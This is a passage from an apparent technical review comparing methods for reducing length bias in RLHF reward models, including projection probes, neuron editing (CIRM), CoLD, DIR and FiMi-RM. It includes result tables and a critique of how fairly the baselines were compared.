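| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8% → 65.7% |

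Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models averaged 69.4% before and after. Their scores hardly depended on length among these 64 answers, even though they penalised deliberate padding. The penalty probably does little harm when a policy's natural answers are similar in length, but more when a question needs a long explanation.

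On AlpacaEval, the correction helped four models slightly and made AllenAI-Llama-8B significantly worse. That model had a mild preference for shorter answers on these prompts, which may have been useful. It also gained the most on the padded maths answers, so a large improvement on that test doesn't predict an improvement in chat.

### Compared with regression on scores

A projection can be applied without fitting a curve to the length effect. It corrects each answer according to how strongly its activation resembles those of padded text, so two 300-word answers can get different corrections. The method assumes that the model represents length mostly along one direction, which may be true of only some models.

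The larger gain is that the developer can assume less about quality. LOWESS treats answers of every length as equally good on average, while the maths probe only requires a padded solution to be as good as the concise one it came from, which is much easier to defend. The probe also handles differences between prompts better. On the AlpacaEval answers, LOWESS cut the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within-prompt correlation was 0.116, no better than the 0.10 before calibration. The projection lowered the within-prompt correlation to 0.04. Pooled calibration can evidently fail within prompts when all the answers come from one small model, although it had worked well on answers from 184 models.

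This advantage depends on the contrasting examples used to build the probe. Fein and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters for open-ended prompts, so they built a new probe for AlpacaEval. They used the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts, then tested the probe on 512 other prompts. This procedure does not hold quality fixed. If the longest answers were also the most informative, the probe would also capture informativeness, and removing it would repeat the main error of regression. The new probe also came from the same benchmark and the same small policy as the test, so these results are weaker evidence of transfer than those on RewardBench 2.

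The projection also needs access to the reward model's weights, or at least its final activations, so it can't be applied to models available only through an interface that returns scores. It takes little compute. For a linear reward head, the developer can replace $\mathbf{w}$ with $\mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})\,\mathbf{p}$ once, and scoring then takes no extra time. Like a LOWESS curve, though, a fixed probe can become outdated as the policy changes. Lamparth and colleagues found that tests on fixed data can miss failures that appear once a policy optimises the corrected reward.

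### How much one direction captures

Fein and colleagues tested whether a single direction holds all the information about length. They trained a classifier to distinguish padded from concise answers by their activations, projected out the direction it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They measured each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random padded answer above a random concise one (0.5 is chance). For AllenAI-Llama-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so almost no information about length remained. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which suggests that this smaller model represents length along several directions.

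The amount of length information left in the activations doesn't match the bias left in the scores. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the least information left but the largest remaining gap on padded maths answers (6.4 points), while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the most information left and the smallest gap among the newer models (3.0 points). The comparison is rough because the classifier and the probe don't use exactly the same direction. But a mismatch is possible, since a reward head may not use the length information in the activations, and it can penalise padding through other features, such as repetition.

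The method also fails when a bias shares its direction with something useful. When the team removed the direction for agreeing with the user, the reward models became less likely to favor responses that agreed with users, whether the users were right or wrong. Removing the length direction could cause the same problem on prompts where longer answers are more helpful.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, object that earlier edits apply a fixed correction to a bias chosen in advance. They edit the reward head for up to seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence:

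$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}}{\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{c}}\,\mathbf{c}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, this projects out the direction $\mathbf{c}$. The method estimates $\mathbf{c}$ from how activations vary with a learned signal for the attribute across ordinary answers, and chooses $\lambda$ so that accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't fall too far. For each new dataset, it then selects the attributes that most affect the scores, without preference labels.

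A single edit using this direction raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 15.7 points on a set of 1,000 human votes for the shorter and usually plainer of two answers. A direction taken straight from the network that learned the attributes raised it by 0.4 points. Combining several edits raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%. Because the shorter answer wins every pair in this set, detecting overcorrection would require a matching set of votes for longer answers.

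The training results are more reassuring. When Qwen3-4B was trained using GRPO with an uncorrected 7B reward model, its answers grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward model, they averaged 285 words, and a language-model judge rated them slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). A second policy produced answers of the same quality with either reward model, but they were shorter with the edited one.

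### Editing individual neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* acts on single neurons throughout the reward model. Its method, CIRM, targets length and four other surface features: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. It works as follows:

1. Run the reward model on 500 random RewardBench examples and record each neuron's activation at the last token.
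2. For each feature, compute the Spearman correlation between the amount of that feature and each neuron's activation.
3. Select the $k$ neurons with the most positive correlations and the $k$ with the most negative.
4. When scoring new answers, replace the activations of these neurons with their median over the 500 examples.

The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effects that pass through an intermediate variable from those that don't. If $m$ stands for the selected neurons and $m^{*}$ for their medians, the corrected comparison of two answers is

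$$r(x_1, m^{*}) - r(x_2, m^{*})$$

Differences in length can no longer affect the result through $m$, but they can still do so through every other neuron.

The team tested seven values of $k$ per feature, from 50 to 5,000, and an automatic search tried 100 of the 16,807 combinations. The search selected 10,000 length neurons out of about 1.2 million for GRM-gemma2-2B, but only 1,000 out of 2.2 million for the larger FsfairX. Most of the selected neurons were in early layers.

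The table compares CIRM against a length penalty of 0.001 per character and against LOWESS. In RM-Bench, the correct answer has the more attractive style in the easy setting, and the wrong answer has it in the hard setting. The policy rows show results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO on pairs that each reward model labelled.

| | Uncorrected | Length penalty | LOWESS | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
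| **GRM-gemma2-2B** | | | | |
| RewardBench: chosen answer longer | 89.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| RewardBench: chosen answer shorter | 89.3% | 91.0% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| RM-Bench: easy | 86.7% | 84.0% | 69.5% | 86.2% |
| RM-Bench: hard | 45.7% | 51.3% | 67.0% | 47.6% |
| DPO pairs with longer chosen answer | 54.9% | 25.7% | 52.7% | 51.7% |
| Policy: win rate | 47.5% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 50.1% |
| Policy: length-controlled win rate | 37.5% | 44.5% | 39.8% | 41.9% |
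| Policy: mean length (characters) | 2,193 | 1,571 | 2,119 | 2,201 |
| **FsfairX** | | | | |
| RewardBench: chosen answer longer | 95.1% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| RewardBench: chosen answer shorter | 77.9% | 85.1% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| RM-Bench: easy | 88.4% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 89.0% |
| RM-Bench: hard | 49.8% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 49.0% |
| DPO pairs with longer chosen answer | 63.2% | 41.1% | 41.7% | 63.4% |
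| Policy: win rate | 49.7% | 46.9% | 47.1% | 51.2% |
| Policy: length-controlled win rate | 37.8% | 44.0% | 43.1% | 39.5% |
| Policy: mean length (characters) | 2,368 | 1,881 | 1,929 | 2,345 |

The paper presents CIRM as a way to reduce length bias without the usual loss of accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better. Some loss is expected there when a model stops relying on length, and CIRM mostly avoided it by changing very little. On pairs where the shorter answer is better, accuracy rose by 0.08 and 0.09 points, or about one test pair for each reward model. When FsfairX labelled the DPO data, it preferred the longer answer just as often with CIRM as without it.

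LOWESS had a much stronger effect, and the right amount of correction differed between the two reward models. On GRM-gemma2-2B, it brought accuracy on the easy and hard RM-Bench settings nearly level while barely lowering the overall score. On FsfairX, it overcorrected, and the model scored 20 points higher when the wrong answer was the more attractive one. The length penalty overcorrected GRM-gemma2-2B when the model was used to label DPO data, so the longer answer won only a quarter of the pairs.

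CIRM improved Llama's win rates with both reward models, with or without the length adjustment, and kept its answers about the same length. With Gemma-2-9B-it as the policy, the unadjusted win rate rose with FsfairX and fell slightly with GRM-gemma2-2B. Several of these differences are only a point or two on 805 prompts, so they could be noise, and edits to the other four features may explain part of the gain. In the run with Llama and FsfairX, leaving the length neurons unedited lowered the length-controlled win rate from 39.5% to 37.1%, but made the answers only 25 characters longer.

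CIRM may have been so weak on FsfairX because the team chose $k$, the number of neurons to edit, by performance on RewardBench examples, where a setting can score well without removing much bias. Editing early layers may also be less effective than editing the last one, since later layers can recover length from unedited neurons. *SteerRM* (2026) edits sparse-autoencoder features, which separate activations into more interpretable parts than single neurons. But it targets formatting, so it doesn't show whether finer edits would work better for length.

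## Comparisons of several corrections on the same reward model

The corrections described so far were mostly tested in separate experiments with different reward models, data and judges, so a better result for one may only reflect an easier setting. Testing several on the same reward model removes most of this problem. Huang and colleagues did this with a length penalty and their own calibration, and the CIRM experiments also included neuron editing. Four other studies compare different combinations, and each also proposes a method that retrains the reward model, which is a useful baseline for corrections that need less compute.

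### The experiments

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a maths solution instead of the whole answer. They trained one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They then compared a length penalty, local averaging, LOWESS and two methods that change training, ALBM (described below) and product-of-experts (Shen and colleagues' method, which absorbs the length signal in a second model). Their own method, CoLD, trains a small model to estimate the part of each score that comes from length, then corrects the score using this estimate and a length penalty. In the full version, both models train together, and an extra loss term penalises correlation between the main model's scores and step length.

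The process reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem, ranking them by their lowest-scoring step. Eight were originals from one of three language models. The other eight were padded copies, in which each step appeared twice or DeepSeek had reworded it at greater length. In a manual check of 300 pairs, 95.3% of the padded versions kept the original meaning.

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025; not the team behind GR3) trained ordinary chat reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs and used them for PPO. Their method, DIR, adds a small classifier that is trained to predict from the reward model's activations whether the chosen answer is the longer one. The reward model learns to predict preferences while giving the classifier as little information about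 length as possible. Unlike a penalty on the correlation between reward and length, this can also remove non-linear relationships.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* proposes FiMi-RM and compares it with a length penalty and ODIN. FiMi-RM first trains an ordinary reward model, then fits a small network to predict that model's scores from length alone. After that, it updates the two in turn, training the reward model on preferences while making its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, with 30,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs for training and 5,000 for testing.

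*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared its causal regularisation method with a standard reward model plus a length penalty, using Llama-3 8B, the AlpacaFarm data and PPO. Causal regularisation sorts answers into bins by length and adds a loss term that grows when score distributions differ between bins. A conditional version does this separately for chosen and rejected answers, so it can still score longer answers higher on average if people chose them more often.

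### The results together

The maths figures in the table are averages over three solvers and two test sets, MATH500 and GSM-Plus. For one solver, they use a corrected LOWESS average of 54.3%, because the published average (47.2%) doesn't match its two components. In the preference tests, the accuracy gap is accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is longer minus accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. Win rates are against the SFT model and are not adjusted for length. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

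| | Remaining length bias | Reward model accuracy | Downstream result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths, best of 16** | **Mean length of picks (tokens)** | | **Correct picks** |
| Standard process reward model | 412 | – | 50.3% |
| Length penalty | 369 | – | 50.4% |
| Product-of-experts | 360 | – | 49.8% |
| ALBM | 465 | – | 47.4% |
| Local averaging | 446 | – | 47.2% |
| LOWESS | 423 | – | 44.2% |
| CoLD without joint training | 302 | – | 51.6% |
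| CoLD | 281 | – | 52.2% |
| **PPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | **Correlation of length and reward** | | **Average of nine benchmarks (without TriviaQA)** |
| Baseline | – | – | 62.8% (66.6%) |
| Open Skywork reward model | – | – | 63.3% (65.1%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 61.4% (63.1%) |
| Product-of-experts | – | – | 63.1% (65.0%) |
| ALBM | – | – | 63.9% (65.4%) |
| DIR | 0.468 (standard model: 0.533) | – | 66.2% (67.5%) |
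| **DPO from Qwen2.5-7B** | **Accuracy gap (points)** | **All test pairs** | **Win rate, mean length (tokens)** |
| Standard reward model | 23.8 | 70.1% | 61.7%, 254 |
| Length penalty | 20.8 | 70.5% | 62.9%, 227 |
| ODIN | 19.1 | 70.1% | 63.2%, 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 7.9 | 69.8% | 67.3%, 174 |
| **DPO from Gemma2-9B** | **Accuracy gap (points)** | **All test pairs** | **Win rate, mean length (tokens)** |
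| Standard reward model | 33.2 | 66.4% | 59.8%, 267 |
| Length penalty | 27.6 | 67.3% | 60.0%, 250 |
| ODIN | 20.1 | 67.8% | 61.2%, 214 |
| FiMi-RM | 2.7 | 67.3% | 61.6%, 189 |
| **PPO from Llama-3 8B** | | | |
| Causal regularisation | Lower with stronger regularisation (plot only) | – | Better quality at a given length than with a length penalty (plot only) |

### The length penalty

In the maths test, the length penalty made the selected answers about 10% shorter without changing accuracy. With DPO, it made answers 6–11% shorter and raised the win rate by about a point or less. These reductions in length were small, and the accuracy gap in the reward model also narrowed only slightly, so the penalty was probably too weak for those models.

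In PPO training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length penalty gave the lowest benchmark average of any correction. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 76.0% on GSM8K and from 72.3% to 65.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but rose from 66.5% to 78.9% on Race, a reading test. With a second policy, OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, the same penalty improved accuracy on GSM8K, while MMLU stayed level. A penalty can evidently harm one policy and suit another, even when the reward is the same.

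Li and colleagues also tested Park and colleagues' length term for DPO. On Arena-Hard, the resulting policies won 41.0% and 46.6% of comparisons with the base model, up from 38.6% and 44.1% for plain DPO, and their answers were slightly shorter. Adding DIR's loss to DPO instead raised the win rates to 45.3% and 49.1%. All of these figures are below 50%, so DPO on this data seems to have made both policies worse, and the corrections only reduced the decline.

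### Why calibration did badly on maths steps

LOWESS was among the best of the corrections that need little compute in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but it came last in the maths test. Accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 8.4 points in all six combinations of solver and test set, and the solutions it selected were no shorter on average. Local averaging did somewhat better but also lost accuracy in every combination.

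Zheng and colleagues conclude that corrections designed for ordinary reward models transfer poorly to process reward models. They don't isolate the cause, but the independence assumption is a likely one. Long steps may be wrong more often, since difficult problems and confused solutions tend to need more text. Calibration would then remove a penalty those steps should receive. Fitting one curve to steps from many problems could add to the error, as in the earlier example of easy and hard prompts.

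Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution probably makes the problem worse. If most steps of a certain length are wrong, calibration can raise a doubtful step's score so far that it is no longer the lowest in the solution. The result is a good reason not to calibrate step scores this way, but weak evidence against calibrating scores for whole chat answers.

The maths test also measures bias in an unusual way. A padded copy is normally as correct as its original, so length bias lowers accuracy only when padding lifts a wrong solution above a correct one. A process reward model that ignored length would pick originals and copies about equally often, so the shortest picks aren't necessarily the least biased. On GSM-Plus with solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, picks averaged 325 tokens with the standard model, 203 with CoLD, and 177 with a penalty 1,000 times as strong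 as CoLD's usual one. CoLD therefore seems to prefer shorter versions instead of ignoring length, and that preference saves tokens but isn't the same as removing a bias.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

ALBM (Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation), which Bu, Huo and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), takes a different approach. It separates the reward into a quality part and a length part, then recombines them with weights that depend on the prompt. If $q$ is the quality score and $\ell$ the length score, the idea is roughly

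$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(y)$$

where $w(x)$ can be large for a request for a detailed guide and small for a yes-or-no question. (This is a simplified formula, not the one in the paper.)

A variable weight may help because a fixed correction can be too strong for explanations and too weak for refusals. But a model that learns the weight from biased preferences may just learn when annotators like long answers.

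ALBM's results depend heavily on the setting. With PPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its benchmark average was second only to DIR's. In the maths test, its picks were longer than the standard model's and about three points less accurate. A speculative explanation is that its prompt analyser gives more weight to length on maths questions because they need detailed reasoning. That rule is sensible for whole answers, but it would favour copies with padded steps, which contain no additional reasoning.

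### How much better the retrained models were

FiMi-RM has the clearest evidence of reduced bias. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the chosen answer was longer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where it was shorter. These changes are far larger than sampling error on 5,000 pairs. With the two kinds of pair weighted equally, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.7%, although it fell slightly on the actual test set. On Gemma2-9B, the equally weighted accuracy rose from 64.2% to 67.7%.

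The fitted curve helps explain why a linear penalty achieved less. Scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. The comparison doesn't include LOWESS, the obvious alternative for fitting a curve like this.

The downstream gains are less consistent. With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, using FiMi-RM instead of the standard reward model raised the win rate by 5.6 points and made answers almost a third shorter. On Gemma2-9B, the gain was only 1.8 points. The test has 805 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate is about 1.7 points, and the 1.8-point gain could easily be noise. With best-of-8 selection, FiMi-RM gained 2.6 points on Qwen and 2.0 on Gemma. Most of the gains from ODIN and the length penalty, with either method, are too small to distinguish from chance.

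DIR reduced bias much less. On RM-Bench, it lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest value among the methods tested. Length still accounted for 22% of the variance in scores, down from 28%. This may be partly because DIR's classifier predicts only which answer is longer, not by how much, so the reward model can retain some information about the size of the difference.

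The standard model's length bias is more surprising given DIR's training data, in which the chosen texts averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, including the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the chosen answers were about 84 tokens shorter on average. Li and colleagues take the positive correlation as evidence that the Bradley–Terry loss itself makes models prone to learning that longer is better.

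That conclusion goes further than the data allow. A few very long rejected answers could have lowered the average difference even if the longer answer won most pairs. The loss has no built-in preference for length, as the analysis of balanced pairs showed, but the starting model might already have associated length with quality, or detailed answers on RM-Bench might really be better. The correlation also seems to be pooled across prompts, so part of it could come from differences between tasks. Still, the result is a warning that shorter chosen answers in the training data don't guarantee an unbiased reward model.

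Most of DIR's average gain with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. DIR's average of 66.2% is 3.4 points above the baseline, which is apparently the policy before PPO. TriviaQA accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, which accounts for 2.6 of those points. PPO on general instructions can hardly have taught the policy that many facts, so it probably changed how the policy formatted its answers. Even the length penalty raised TriviaQA accuracy by almost 15 points.

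Without TriviaQA, DIR's lead over the baseline shrinks to 0.9 points, and the length penalty, product-of-experts and ALBM all fall below the baseline. The open Skywork reward model is a better comparison for DIR, since it has the same size and training data but no length correction. DIR's lead over that model is still 2.4 points without TriviaQA, mostly from instruction following and Race. With the second policy, DIR gained 3.6 points over the baseline, and that gain depended less on TriviaQA. These results are fairly good evidence of some improvement, but they don't show that reduced length bias caused it.

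In a direct comparison on Arena-Hard, DIR's policy beat the baseline 54.3% of the time and used 679 tokens on average, compared with the baseline's 754. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval around that win rate is about four points either way, so the evidence for a preference is borderline. Li and colleagues also report that adding DIR to DPO on the second policy raised the average score by 6.8 points, to 60.1%, but the nine published scores average 56.3%, which reduces the gain to 3.1 points.

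CoLD had the best average in the maths test, but much of its advantage depended on the solver. On MATH500, it scored 4.4 points higher than the standard model with solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but only 0.2 and 1.0 points higher with the other two solvers. Zheng and colleagues mark some very small gains as statistically significant, including one from 30.4% to 31.0% by the version without joint training. That gain is three problems out of 500, which is too few to be significant in a two-sided paired test. The reduction in length was much more consistent, and the chosen solutions were shorter with every solver on both test sets.

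The length penalty accounted for much of this shortening. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the responses selected by the full method averaged 258 tokens, compared with 366 without the penalty. The penalty also raised accuracy by 0.8 points. It takes little compute and remained useful even after joint training. The version that left the process reward model unchanged achieved most of the benefit.

### Which baselines had a fair chance

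Researchers usually tune their own method and run the alternatives with default settings. The usual default for the length penalty is 0.001, which Li and colleagues used, as did Huang and colleagues and the CIRM team in their comparisons. Li and colleagues don't specify whether they measure length in tokens or characters, so the strength of their penalty is uncertain by a factor of about four.

The penalty's strength can matter more than the choice of method. Zheng and colleagues varied CoLD's penalty from 0.00001 to 0.1 per token. With solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, average accuracy was 49.3% at 0.0001, 40.7% at 0.01 and 35.3% at 0.1. Process reward scores lie between 0 and 1, so at 0.1 a ten-token difference in length shifts the score by as much as the whole range. They ran this sweep on the same test sets as the main comparison, which gives CoLD a further advantage. They report no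 similar search for the simple penalty or LOWESS. The penalty baseline apparently used the same strength as CoLD, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap in length.

Wang and colleagues gave the penalty the fairest test of the four. They trained 56 baseline policies with four KL coefficients, two learning rates and seven penalty strengths from 0 to 0.001, and compared them with 60 policies that used causal regularisation. They plotted quality against length for all the policies, much as in the ODIN experiments. Policies trained with either version of causal regularisation had higher average quality than the baseline policies, and the best of them at a given length were also better than the best baseline policies.

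Even this comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the 60 policies came from 15 reward models with different bins and regularisation strengths, while the baseline apparently used a single reward model. Reward models vary by chance from one training run to the next, so the best of 15 is likely to be better than an average one. Training 15 standard reward models with different random seeds would show how much of the advantage comes from this. The plots also give no numerical estimate of the remaining length bias or the reward model's accuracy, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement was.

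Reproducing someone else's method causes similar problems. ODIN was competitive in the FiMi-RM experiments but did badly in those by Kim and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues. Product-of-experts improved maths accuracy with one solver and lowered it with the other two. A baseline's poor result may therefore reflect the new implementation or settings more than the method.

### Why the accuracy figures don't form one ranking

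"Accuracy" means something different in each part of the table. In the maths test, it is the share of problems for which the process reward model picked a correct solution, so it depends on how many correct solutions the model had to choose from. The same standard model scored 57.9% with solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 44.8% with solutions from MuggleMath-13B. DIR's benchmark scores measure the policy after PPO, and FiMi-RM's accuracy measures agreement with human preferences. CoLD's score of 52.2% therefore doesn't show that it is worse than FiMi-RM, which scored 69.8%.

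Even on the same task, the ranking of reward models can change with the test set. In the FiMi-RM experiments, the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of test pairs, and FiMi-RM had the lowest overall accuracy of the four Qwen reward models. If the share of longer chosen answers were 40%, and accuracy stayed the same both on those pairs and on the rest, FiMi-RM would rank first with 68.9%, ahead of the length penalty (67.3%), ODIN (67.1%) and the standard model (66.4%). It would overtake the standard model if the share fell below about 55%.
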